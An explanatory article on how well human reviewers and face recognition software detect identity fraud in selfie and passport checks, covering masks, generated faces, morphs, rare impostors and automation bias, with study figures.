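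Liveness tests are meant to establish that a living person was present. Active tests require the user to do something, such as turn their head, while passive tests only analyse the images. The US Department of Homeland Security has compared liveness products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, which also tested face matching and identity document checks. In the matching part, 16 vendors' systems compared smartphone selfies of 1,632 volunteers with their identity documents, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*.

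The liveness systems varied widely in effectiveness. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* described the state of the art as better than document validation but "far worse than matching". Software is therefore strongest at matching, the task a human reviewer repeats, and weaker at liveness detection and document validation, for which a reviewer with two still images has almost no evidence.

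Some products did very well. One vendor, Identy.io, reported that its active test missed none of the attacks, the best result among 6 active and 12 passive systems, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. How reassuring that is depends partly on the number of attacks. If a system misses none of n independent attacks, its true miss rate could still be as high as about

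3 / n

with 95% confidence. For 100 attacks that is 3%, and for 1,000 it is 0.3%. The figure also applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. A good result against props held up to a camera doesn't show that the system would notice images that never passed through the camera.

To close that second gap, the company needs some control over how it receives the picture. Ngan and Grother suggest dedicated phone apps with defences against both kinds of attack, or trusted equipment, such as a photo booth, that sends the picture straight to the agency and uses cryptography to prevent tampering. They also advise investigators to read the image file's metadata, which can include the date, location, camera and any editing software. If a selfie was supposedly taken this morning but is dated last year, the reviewer has reason to question it. But metadata can be missing, and Ngan and Grother expect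 a determined attacker to edit it, so metadata that looks normal is only weak evidence that the picture is genuine.

A reviewer could better judge a suspected copy if they could see the video of the capture session, the result of the liveness test and the record of which device sent the images. A single frame leaves most of this out.

### Realistic masks

A silicone mask is harder to catch with a test for movement, because it moves with the wearer's head and mouth. *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task* (Robertson, Sanders and colleagues, 2020) describes a young Asian man who wore one to travel on the stolen passport of an elderly white man. He passed several identity checks at Hong Kong airport and boarded a flight to Canada. He was caught only because he took the mask off during the flight and another passenger told the crew.

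The researchers set up a mock passport desk at the London Science Museum, where 54 visitors compared a passport with a "traveller" who sat two metres away in a silicone mask. Half of the visitors got a passport with a photo of him in the mask, and 82% accepted it. The other half got a photo of a real man who resembled the mask, to simulate a traveller who had bought a mask to suit a stolen passport. Only 8% accepted that photo, which is two people out of about 27.

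Few visitors noticed the mask. Seven of the 54 mentioned it when asked if there was any other reason to refuse the traveller entry. By the researchers' count, another five detected it when a checklist raised the possibility of a disguise. The paper also reports that 36% ticked "disguised appearance" on that list, and doesn't explain the difference. More visitors had doubts about his business trip or wanted to search his luggage for drugs.

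Finally, the researchers told the visitors about mask fraud and asked directly whether the man was wearing a mask, and 90 per cent said yes. He was masked for every visitor, so the experiment can't show how many would have said the same about a bare face. That makes the result weaker support for warning reviewers than it may seem. In an earlier study that Robertson and colleagues describe, viewers had to pick the mask out of an array of photos, and nearly every real face was mistaken for the mask by at least one viewer.

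Sanders, Ueda and colleagues (2019), in *More human than human*, used photographs, which are closer to what a selfie reviewer sees. People in Britain and Japan saw a real face beside a realistic mask and had to say which was the mask. One group saw each pair for half a second and was wrong 33% of the time. A second group had unlimited time and was wrong 20% of the time. Guessing would produce errors 50% of the time, and the first group was wrong only about 2% of the time with ordinary party masks. A reviewer has a harder job than these viewers because nobody tells him that one of the two faces is a mask.

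Scores on the Glasgow Face Matching Test did not predict who would notice the mask at the museum. Visitors who detected it early had averaged 83% on the test, and the others 81%. A company that hires reviewers who are good at comparing faces may therefore get no better protection against masks. Some people do seem to be much better than others at spotting masks, and *Individual differences in hyper-realistic mask detection* suggests that the area just under the eyes may help reveal them. In person, an officer who suspects a mask can ask for a fingerprint if the passport holds one. A remote service depends on its liveness test, so it should ask the vendor whether anyone has tried the product against masks like these.

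### Faces that software made

Software can now generate a convincing photo of someone who doesn't exist, which a fraudster could use to open an account. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell such faces from real ones in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*. They showed 80 real photos and 80 faces made by StyleGAN3, a face generator, one at a time for up to ten seconds. The viewers were ordinary volunteers and super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to identify faces.

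Separate groups first had about five minutes of training. They saw examples of flaws, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, and practised on up to 20 faces with feedback. In the table, d' measures how well viewers told generated faces from real ones. The share of real faces called fake, F, is an estimate from each group's average d' and c, using z(F) = −c − d'/2.

| Viewers | Generated faces detected | Real faces called fake (estimate) | d' |
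|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, untrained | 31% | 46% | −0.49 |
| Ordinary, trained | 51% | 51% | −0.07 |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 37% | 0.02 |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 36% | 0.74 |

The negative d' means that untrained volunteers judged generated faces to be real more often than photographs. Training raised their performance to chance. The trained super-recognisers did better, and the estimates suggest they caught more fakes without mistaking more real faces for fakes. They would still be of little use as a filter. If 10 of 1,000 new customers had generated faces, the best group in the table would flag about six of them and about 360 genuine customers.

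Training people to spot flaws also works only while generators leave them. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026) instead describes drawing people's attention to six overall qualities of a face: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. Generated faces tend to be more symmetrical, well proportioned and attractive than real ones, and untrained people mistake this for a sign of a real person. Detection accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour, according to *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, a press release from UVic, the Canadian university that replicated the result. From a starting accuracy of, say, 50%, that could mean a rise to about 65% if the figure is relative, or about 80% if it is in percentage points.

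Five months earlier, some of the same researchers were much less hopeful. They tested 125 people, including 36 super-recognisers, and found that most overrated their ability to spot generated faces. The super-recognisers had only a modest advantage, so UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) concluded that the skill is not one "that can be easily trained or learned". The later study is better evidence on whether people can learn the skill because its participants were trained. But it used only StyleGAN faces, and ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) acknowledges that the team doesn't yet know whether the benefit lasts or extends to other generators.

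These experiments used invented people, whereas an impostor trying to pass a selfie check on an existing account needs a picture of its real owner. A good fake of a driver with a crooked nose will have the crooked nose, so looking for unusual symmetry may not help. Knowing the person may not help either. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* reports this result for celebrities, using images made with ChatGPT. The researchers suspect that the software does best with the most famous people, so an ordinary driver may be harder to imitate for now. A company can't count on that for long. Controlling the capture is a better defence, because it makes a generated image harder to submit.

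### Two people in one enrolment photo

A morph is one image blended from two people's faces so that it resembles both. If a passport office accepts a morph, two people can travel on the same passport. The document is genuine, so its watermarks and special inks don't reveal the fraud. At the border, the officer compares the traveller with a photo that only partly shows them, so neither "same person" nor "different people" is an accurate answer.

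In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs* (Robertson, Kramer and Burton, 2017), 28 students acted as passport officers and decided whether a face matched a passport photo. They accepted 91% of true photos, 8% of photos of somebody else and 68% of equal blends, or morphs, of the two faces. Another 42 students first learned about morphs and could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". They accepted only 21% of the equal morphs as matches. Individual students spotted between 14% and 100% of these morphs, and some who matched ordinary faces perfectly were very poor at detecting them.

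That solution may not work against better morphs, because these had visible faults, including a ghostly second outline that the instructions told students to look for. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, removed such faults, as a serious fraudster presumably would. When 40 people practised choosing the morph from two faces, with feedback after each answer, they were right 51% of the time and didn't improve. In a separate experiment by Robertson's team, people doing the same task with cruder morphs had been right 89% of the time.

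The team also sent 47 students around a university campus to show passers-by a small printed photo and ask, "Is the image a photo of me?" Each of the 1,410 passers-by saw one photo, which was either a real photo of the student, a morph or a photo of the student's lookalike. They then read tips about morphs and said whether they thought the photo was a morph.

| Photo shown | Accepted as a photo of the student | Called a morph after reading the tips |
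|---|---|---|
| The student | 83% | 36% |
| Morph of student and lookalike | 49% | 64% |
| The lookalike | 16% | 44% |

Before the tips, only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph mentioned computer manipulation or anything like it. After the tips, most people who saw a morph identified it as one, but more than a third of those who saw an ordinary photo of the student also called it a morph. In 18 of 19 pairs, passers-by accepted the morph more often for one person than for the other, which is a weakness for fraudsters who want it to pass for both.

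In the largest test, professionals did only a little better than students. For *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022) recruited professional identity checkers from more than 40 countries. They measured accuracy as the average of the share of morphs detected and the share of genuine photos cleared, so guessing would score 50%.

In one task, 469 professionals judged a suspect photo shown beside a trusted photo from an automated border gate. They averaged 64.1% accuracy, and individual scores ranged from about 20% to 99.5%. The 103 students who did the same task averaged 56.9%. In a second task, 410 professionals saw only the suspect photo and averaged 59.0%. Specialists in face comparison were the best group in both tasks, averaging 72.6% with the trusted photo and 64.6% without it.

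Longer training in face comparison made no reliable difference with two images. Godage and colleagues also call the difference with one image non-significant, although their p-value (0.018) is below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Hardly any of this training covered morphs. The four detection algorithms in the study were more accurate than the human average.

Algorithms also benefit from a trusted second photo, as Ngan and Grother explain. Programs that examine a single image look for traces of blending, and often fail on morphs made with tools that weren't in their training data. Programs that also use a live photo can compare the identities, and their accuracy is more consistent across kinds of morph. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Ngan said in May 2026 that one of the leading programs of this type would catch roughly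 72% of morphs while wrongly flagging 1 in 100 genuine photos.

Nobody knows how common morphs are, which matters to whoever investigates the alarms. If 20 of 100,000 travellers carried one, such a program would catch about 14 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other travellers. About one alarm in 70 would be real. Ngan suggested running the software behind the scenes at first and investigating the flagged cases afterwards.

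Under the NIST guidance, the officer responds to each alarm by looking for visible faults and for features that differ, then taking a new, high-quality photo of the traveller. Ordinary face recognition software compares the passport photo, the gate photo and the new photo with one another. Two live photos of one person should score very high. If the photo in a fairly new passport scores much lower against them than is usual for the same person, the photo may be a morph. Ageing, surgery, injury or a poor photo can also lower the score, so even this comparison may be inconclusive. Ngan and Grother expect morphs of twins or same-sex siblings to be even harder for people to detect, because the original faces are so similar.

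Keeping morphs out is easier than finding them later. If a trained member of staff takes the photo and sends it directly to the passport office, the applicant has no chance to alter it. This costs money, and some applicants would have to travel a long way, so the guidance also suggests letting certified photographers take the pictures at places such as post offices. A company that lets users upload their own enrolment photo could do the equivalent by capturing the photo in its own app, with a liveness test.

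### The right face under the wrong name

A man can commit enrolment fraud without manipulating an image, by using a stolen or forged identity document to enrol with his own face. The enrolment photo and later live frames then show the same person, and the real owner of the name appears in neither. There is no experiment to report on how well reviewers detect this from the two images, because the images contain no evidence of it. All the evidence lies in how the company linked the name to the face at enrolment.

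Remote services usually make that connection by asking for a photo of an identity document. Software did worst at this step in the Homeland Security tests, and it can have trouble even finding the face on the document. In an earlier round, many systems struggled to read the portrait, often because the image was rotated, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

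The chip in a modern passport is a better source than a photo of the page. It holds the portrait and personal details, with a digital signature from the issuing state. A phone that reads the chip can check the signature, which shows that the state issued the data and that nobody has changed them since. This defeats a forger who swaps the printed portrait, but it can't show that the state gave the passport to the right person. Someone who tricked the passport office with a false application or a morph also has a chip with a valid signature.

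The issuing office can look for such cases in its own records by comparing a renewal photo with all the earlier photos under that name, and by searching the whole database for the same face under a different name. Ngan and Grother recommend both checks. A first-time applicant should get only weak matches in the search, so a strong one needs an explanation. The search won't find someone who has never applied before, so the office has to rely on interviews and other records for that person. A private company has fewer records, but it can still search its own customers for one face with several names, within the limits of privacy law.

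### The right person, acting for someone else

The check can fail to do its job even when all four claims are true. A driver who rents out his account can take the selfie himself and then hand the phone to the person who will drive. The match is correct, the face is live and the name is his. A partner or a criminal can force somebody to take a selfie to open a bank account or approve a payment, and the picture will show a genuine customer. A reviewer might notice that the customer looks frightened, but plenty of people look tense or unhappy in ordinary selfies, and many apps ask for a neutral expression.

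More frequent checks at unpredictable times make renting an account less convenient. A passenger's report that the driver looks different from his photo is also valuable, because the passenger sees who is driving.

The usual remedy for coercion is to call or message the customer at a number or address she registered earlier. This works well against a thief who has her photo but not her phone, and it gives a customer who was tricked a chance to say so. It works much less well if the person threatening her is in the same room and can read the message too. A delay before a large payment goes through, or a code that seems to work normally but secretly raises an alarm, would give her a better chance. Either would help her more than a second look at the selfie, because she did take it herself.

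## Which cases reach the reviewer, and under what working conditions

In most of the face matching experiments described so far, half the pairs showed two different people. Impostors are rare in a real queue, and software has often chosen which cases the reviewer sees. The reviewer may also be tired or in a hurry. An employer therefore can't tell from a good score on a laboratory test how many impostors a reviewer will catch at work.

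### When impostors are rare

Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, tested whether viewers miss more mismatched pairs when such pairs are rare. The photos were taken a year and a half apart on average. Mueller and colleagues report that viewers missed 25% of the mismatches when these made up half of all pairs, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. Papesh's own article in Scientific American, *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*, gives the higher figure as 45%. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. It also occurs in baggage screening, where people miss weapons more often when weapons are rare.

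Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the effect. In further experiments, Papesh and Goldinger let viewers correct their answers, made them say how certain they were, or gave them a second look at some pairs. The effect persisted each time, so an "Are you sure?" button on the review screen would probably do little to reduce it.

Viewers seem mostly to lower their threshold for calling a pair a match. That makes sense if they want to be right as often as possible and treat all errors as equally bad. If p is the share of mismatch pairs, the response bias that gives the most correct answers is

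c = ln(p / (1 − p)) / d'

The table applies this formula to a viewer with the Sydney passport officers' sensitivity, a d' of 2.635.

| Mismatch pairs in the queue | Best c | Mismatch pairs accepted | Match pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 in 10 | −0.83 | 31% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.62 | 90% | 0.004% |

When one case in 1,000 is an impostor, a reviewer with the highest possible percentage of correct answers would let nine out of ten impostors through. A company that wants to catch them has to treat missing an impostor as a much worse error than rejecting a genuine driver, and make sure its reviewers know this.

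When mismatches are rare, professionals miss them about as often as the public does. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, ran three online experiments with 78, 704 and 1,462 people. Some were police officers, security guards, border patrol officers or bar staff who check IDs at work. Everyone judged 100 pairs of faces, of which 10, 50 or 90 were mismatches. In the two larger experiments, each pair consisted of a video of a person turning their head and a passport photo taken at least six months before or after it.

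Papesh imagines a bouncer outside a college bar who catches a dozen fake IDs in an evening, and contrasts him with an airport screener who hardly ever sees one. Weatherford and colleagues found that bar staff's experience with fake IDs did not protect them from missing more impostors when impostors were rare, although the researchers had thought it could. How often impostors appear in the current queue probably matters more than how often the reviewer met them in an earlier job.

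In the largest experiment, the share of mismatches accounted for about 19% of the variation in people's decision threshold (c) but only about 1% of the variation in their ability to tell faces apart (d'), which barely changed. When matches were rare instead of mismatches, people moved their threshold the other way and wrongly rejected more matches.

Some experiments have not found that viewers miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* lists two in which the frequency of mismatches did not significantly affect performance. The choice of photos may partly explain why results differ. In *You shall not pass*, the effect of rarity was stronger with photos taken at least a year apart than with photos from the same day, perhaps because viewers can more easily attribute differences in appearance to the passing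 of time.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. Weatherford and colleagues describe an experiment in which people sorted coloured dots into blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, they began to call some purple dots blue. Reviewers who hardly ever see an impostor could similarly start to suspect honest drivers. The face matching results mostly point towards missed impostors, but this may not be true of every review team.

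### What a rejection is worth

Suppose a company sends 10,000 selfies to its reviewers, and ten come from impostors. If the reviewers make errors at the rates measured in the Sydney officers' live test, they miss 14% of impostors and reject 6% of genuine users. On average, they catch 8.6 impostors and reject about 599 of the 9,990 genuine users, so only 1.4% of the people they reject are impostors.

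If the reviewers instead miss half of the impostors because impostors are rare, and still reject 6% of genuine users, they catch five impostors and the share falls to 0.8%. That figure is probably too low, because reviewers who miss more impostors by leaning towards accepting will also accept more genuine users. With a d' of 2.635, a reviewer who accepts half of all impostors rejects only about 0.4% of genuine users, or 42 people.

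| Reviewers | Impostors caught, of 10 | Genuine users rejected, of 9,990 | Rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss 14% of impostors, reject 6% of genuine users | 8.6 | 599 | 1.4% |
| Miss 50%, reject 6% | 5 | 599 | 0.8% |
| Miss 50%, same d' as in the first row | 5 | 42 | 11% |

The reviewers in the last row let through more than three times as many impostors as those in the first, but they make fewer errors overall (47 compared with about 601) because they wrongly reject far fewer honest drivers.

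These figures apply when a person looks at every selfie. If software checks the selfies first and refers only its non-matches, as at Uber, reviewers see a different mix of cases. At the best error rate NIST reports for kiosk photos, the software would reject about 334 of the 9,990 genuine users. If it also rejected all ten impostors, the reviewers would get 344 cases, and about one in 34 would be an impostor instead of one in 1,000. With the Sydney officers' error rates, the reviewers would wrongly uphold only about 20 of the 334 rejections and accept one or two of the impostors.

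That is a much better result, but it is too optimistic. The officers' error rates come from an ordinary mix of good photos, whereas the 334 genuine users had photos too poor for the software to match. The software is also unlikely to reject all ten impostors.

### Candidate lists at the passport office

The reviewer's task is harder still when software searches a large database for similar faces. The Australian Passport Office uses such searches to find applicants who already hold a passport under another name. For each applicant, the software lists the most similar existing passport photos, and an officer decides whether any of them shows the applicant.

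*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested people on lists of this kind. For each applicant, the software picked the eight closest faces from more than a million passport photos. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the weakest candidate with an earlier photo of the applicant. The people tested had to choose the applicant's face or say it wasn't there.

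| Viewers | Applicants' ages | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 36 students, no time limit per list | 40 to 47 | 45.1% |
| The same students | 14 to 22 | 41.1% |
| The same students | 6 to 13 | 39.0% |
| 48 students and members of the public, 18 seconds per list | All three groups | 47.6% |
| 24 passport review staff, 18 seconds | All three groups | 48.1% |
| 7 facial examiners, 18 seconds | All three groups | 69.1% |

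Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, better than the review staff, but would never have caught a fraud. The review staff used this software in their daily work, and their years of service made no difference to their scores. Individual passport staff scored between 20% and 85%.

The examiners, who spend much more of their day comparing faces in detail, did far better. They missed the right face as often as the other groups but chose a wrong one less often. Only seven examiners took part, so it is uncertain how much better they were.

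Children were the hardest to match, even though their photos were about six years apart on average, compared with nearly ten for adults. Ageing can't explain all the errors, because viewers also did badly when the list contained no photo of the applicant. White and colleagues attribute the difficulty to how closely the other candidates resembled the applicant. The software picked them from over a million faces, while researchers who choose lookalikes by hand usually have only a small collection.

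An odd result in the same study fits this explanation. People usually find faces of other ethnic groups harder to match, but here viewers judged 52.3% of the lists correctly for non-Caucasian applicants and 48.1% for Caucasian ones. The researchers suggest this may be because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had many more faces to search for a close lookalike of a Caucasian applicant. If they are right, the reviewer's job gets harder as the database grows, even if the software stays just as accurate.

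The real work differs from the test because fraud is rare. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. At that rate, an officer who checks 60 lists a day, the average they give, would see a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, and some of those applicants have no earlier passport to find. Matches are therefore rare in these searches, whereas in a selfie check they are common. In experiments by Weatherford and colleagues, people became reluctant to say that two photos showed the same person when matches were rare. Officers may do the same and miss applicants with a second identity.

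A selfie reviewer has an easier task because there is one candidate to compare instead of eight. But a company that sends reviewers only the pairs with borderline scores also removes the easy pairs, so its reviewers will probably do worse than they would on a random sample of selfies.

### Whether people and software find the same pairs hard

How much worse reviewers do depends on whether the pairs the software gets wrong are also hard for people. Suppose the software gets ten pairs in 1,000 wrong, and a reviewer working alone gets 80% of all pairs right. The reviewer can correct eight of the ten if they are as accurate on those pairs as on the rest, but only four if their accuracy on them drops to 40%.

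In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) gave four face matching tests to people and to six commercial recognition systems, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. They compared how hard each pair of faces was for people and for the systems. A correlation of 1 would mean exactly the same order of difficulty, and 0 would mean no relationship.

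| Compared | Match pairs | Mismatch pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People and software | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| One system and another | 0.72 | 0.57 |

People and software find some of the same pairs hard, but the overlap is only moderate. A human reviewer therefore offers a more independent second opinion than another algorithm would, especially on mismatch pairs. However, an independent opinion helps little if it is often wrong. The best system made only six errors in 700 pairs, while people were wrong about a quarter of the time. In the experiments by Mueller and colleagues, the software judged all 160 pairs correctly and viewers in a pilot test averaged only 64%, so a reviewer can only introduce errors on pairs like those.

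Hancock and colleagues also digitally altered photos so that women looked like men and men looked like women, then paired each with an unaltered photo of the same person. Five of the six systems still declared a match for at least 88% of the altered faces. When the researchers changed a face's apparent race, the systems' acceptance rates ranged from zero to 76%. These matches weren't strictly wrong, since the underlying face was the same, but a human reviewer would have rejected most of the pairs at a glance. This is the best argument for having a person check high-scoring matches too, although the experiment can't show how often a real impostor of the wrong sex gets a high score.

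The systems date from 2019, and newer software may have different weaknesses. *The influence of face recognition ability and race* (Dobolyi, Greenspan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgements of 4,000 people with those of commercial and open-source software, using 329 standardised photos. People and software usually agreed on how similar two faces were. People with a natural talent for recognising faces agreed with the software at least 15% more often than others did, according to a University of Notre Dame news release, *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* (Roddel, 2026).

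Two judges who are usually right will often agree for that reason alone. Agreement between talented reviewers and the software therefore doesn't show that they see faces the same way, or that the reviewers are less useful as a check. A company would need to know whether the reviewers and the software are wrong about the same pairs, and a general rate of agreement doesn't measure that.

### Long shifts, short deadlines and no feedback

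Poor working conditions mainly help impostors. In earlier experiments that Fysh and Bindemann summarise, viewers got worse at spotting mismatch pairs as a long session went on, while their accuracy with match pairs stayed largely stable. Time pressure and lack of sleep also made people particularly worse at spotting mismatches. A company may not notice, because honest drivers still get through and complaints don't rise.

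More breaks may not be enough to keep reviewers accurate. Weatherford and colleagues cite an experiment in which enforced rest and moving to another desk did not keep accuracy up during a long face matching task. Shorter sessions separated by other duties might work better, but we can't tell from that experiment how short they would have to be.

The effect of a deadline depends on how much time people need. The 18-second limit in the passport test probably did little harm, since students without a limit took only about ten seconds per list (50 minutes for 300 lists) and did no better than the group with the limit. A target of three or four seconds per selfie would be more worrying.

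On average, police officers, guards and other security staff in Weatherford and colleagues' largest experiment reported working shifts of about nine hours and spending three and a half of them checking IDs. Bar staff reported working about eight hours and spending just over four on IDs. People who spent longer checking IDs at work made no more errors in the experiment, but the researchers didn't test people at set points in a shift, so the results don't show how accurate they are after three hours of checking.

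Of the 403 professionals who checked IDs in their current job, only about a third reported any training and about a quarter reported feedback. Those who used digital aids at work wrongly accepted about 12 percentage points more mismatched pairs in the experiment, where they had no such aids, than those who did not. The cause is unclear because few people used these aids, which ranged from watermark checkers to face searches of mugshots.

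Weatherford and colleagues told some viewers after every answer whether they had been right, and in other versions made them look at the pair again. Viewers still missed rare mismatches (the low-prevalence effect), and in *You shall not pass* feedback made the effect worse. This is probably because when nine pairs in ten are genuine, viewers mostly learn from feedback that pairs are genuine. A company also can't give feedback after every real check, because it doesn't know the right answer in the cases it sends to a reviewer.

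A company that plants known pairs in the queue to measure its reviewers can also use them to give reviewers some feedback. White and colleagues suggest the same kind of measurement for candidate lists. Making mismatches less rare this way would take many planted pairs. In a queue of 10,000 selfies with ten impostors, the company would have to plant 1,100 mismatch pairs to raise their share to 10%, the level at which Papesh and Goldinger's viewers still missed nearly half of the mismatches. To raise it to 50%, it would have to plant 9,980 and almost double the reviewers' workload. A few hundred planted pairs would be enough to estimate how many impostors the team as a whole lets through, provided the pairs look like real cases and reviewers can't tell which ones are planted.

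## How the machine's verdict and other on-screen information sway the reviewer

Besides the two faces, a reviewer's screen usually shows other information, such as the software's verdict, a similarity score, the driver's name or a passenger's complaint. Experiments confirm a common worry about human review, that people matching faces tend to follow a machine's verdict even when it is wrong. This is called automation bias. But people also overturn correct verdicts, and when the software is accurate, this usually causes more of their errors than automation bias does.

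### What a label does to the threshold

Fysh and Bindemann (2018) showed people pairs of faces with a label that supposedly came from face recognition software. As Carragher and Hancock describe the study, the label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. People did best when the label was right. Telling them to ignore the labels didn't remove the effect, according to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. After a round in which every label was right and participants got feedback on their answers, they relied on the labels more and made more errors when a label was wrong. A reviewer who checks every result of accurate software has much the same experience, because nearly every verdict is right.

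Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the labels drew attention away from the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this explanation in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale of certainty. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw the label "same person" or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so the labels were right only half the time.

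| Label | Match pairs accepted | Mismatch pairs accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted viewers' response bias (c), which is how much resemblance they required before they called a pair a match. Viewers accepted more pairs, both matching and mismatched, under "same person" and fewer of both under "different people", but they could still tell faces apart about equally well. If the labels had distracted them, sensitivity (d') should have fallen under both labels, and viewers would have confused matching and mismatched pairs more often, as they did with pixelated photos.

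Sensitivity (d') was 0.15 lower with the "same person" label than with no label. This difference could be due to chance, but the experiment can't rule out a small loss of sensitivity. The label also shifted bias, moving ratings by an average of 0.39 of a step on the seven-point scale. The full step described in the paper's abstract applies only around the middle of the scale.

A blurred photo makes a reviewer worse whatever the truth is, whereas a shifted threshold helps when the label is right and hurts when it is wrong. The labels in this experiment contained no information, so following them gained nothing overall. Suppose people had reacted in the same way to software that was right 95% of the time, with equal numbers of match and mismatch pairs. Their accuracy would have been

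match pairs: 0.95 × 72% + 0.05 × 66% = 71.7%

mismatch pairs: 0.95 × 83% + 0.05 × 75% = 82.6%

Reviewers' overall accuracy was about 77% with a label, compared with 75.5% without one and 95% for the software alone. With accurate software, a shift of this size would do little harm, but the reviewer would also gain almost nothing.

The label had the same effect whether it supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's identifications (18%) than a computer's (8%). In systems with two reviewers, such as Uber's, a second reviewer who can see the first one's decision is therefore likely to be swayed by it as by any other label, which would make the two opinions less than fully independent.

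Uber's reviewers also know that the software has rejected every selfie they see, which amounts to labelling each one "different people". Going by these results, this should make them slightly stricter. But Howard and colleagues point out that most non-matches at a border have an innocent explanation, so staff may get into the habit of explaining them away and overruling the software. We can't tell from the experiment which influence is stronger in a queue of selfies.

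### Five experiments with a better system

The advice people received in Carragher and Hancock's experiments was much better than Howard's labels. People in the UK first judged 84 pairs online without help, half of them mismatches. They then judged another 84 with the software's verdict shown below the question, while a control group saw the word "offline". Participants were told to correct the software when they thought it was wrong. The real system had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers planted errors. In most of the experiments, they reversed the verdicts on the pairs that had scored closest to the system's threshold.

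Each group in the table had between 38 and 53 people. They knew how accurate the software was except where the table says otherwise.

| What people saw | Software alone | People alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Verdict | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Verdict, accuracy not stated | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
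| Verdict | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Verdict, accuracy not stated | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |
| Verdict, wrong on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Verdict, wrong on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

Accurate software improved people's results by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the control groups hardly changed. But everyone who had accurate software would have done better, on average, by copying its answers.

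The first row shows how much of the shortfall came from overturning correct verdicts. People with the 97.6% software made about 14 errors in 84 pairs, and the software was wrong on only two of those pairs. Even if they accepted both wrong verdicts, the other 12 errors must have come from overturning correct ones, about one in seven. A reviewer who corrected both of the software's errors would beat it only if they overturned fewer than one in 40 of its correct verdicts.

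People also followed the machine's verdict when it was wrong. In the experiment with the 97.6% software and no similarity score, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points on mismatch pairs and 5 on match pairs. These figures come from only four pairs of faces, and accuracy rose slightly on one of them.

The last experiment in the series provides more software errors to analyse. One group saw wrong verdicts on easy pairs, which between 89% and 99% of people had judged correctly by themselves. Carragher and Hancock expected this group to notice such obvious errors and outperform the software, but it didn't. Wrong verdicts reduced accuracy on these easy pairs, though less than on hard pairs. The group's overall gain was no larger than that of people whose software erred on hard pairs. This weakens the argument that a human reviewer will catch the software's obvious mistakes.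 Reviewers will catch many of them, but fewer than they would without seeing the verdict.

The software that was right only 54.8% of the time did not reliably lower people's accuracy, even when they had heard only that it would be right on "most" trials. So people don't follow a machine blindly. They apparently noticed that its verdicts were poor, perhaps because many of the errors were on pairs they could judge themselves. But they couldn't tell which individual verdicts of a good system were wrong.

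Sensitivity rose with accurate software, from 1.67 to 2.34 in the first row of the table. This is consistent with Howard and colleagues' finding that labels moved the threshold and left sensitivity about the same. When most verdicts are right, the threshold mostly moves in the right direction, down for match pairs and up for mismatch pairs. Reviewers then score as better at telling matches from mismatches over the whole set of pairs, even if they see the faces no more clearly.

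### Trust, and the people who beat the software

A reviewer who trusts the software is likely to overturn fewer right verdicts but accept more wrong ones. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) found both effects in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, which tested 160 people in the US on a newer version of the Glasgow test. Participants' accuracy rose from 82.2% on the 40 pairs they judged alone to 91.3% on the 40 they judged with verdicts that were right 95% of the time.

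The 130 people who said beforehand that they trusted the software typically gained 10 percentage points in accuracy when they saw its verdicts, compared with about 6 for the 30 who didn't trust it. But the software was wrong on two of the 40 pairs. With its verdict shown, the trusting group judged an average of 1.06 of those two correctly, and the others 1.33. Without a verdict, both groups had averaged about 1.55.

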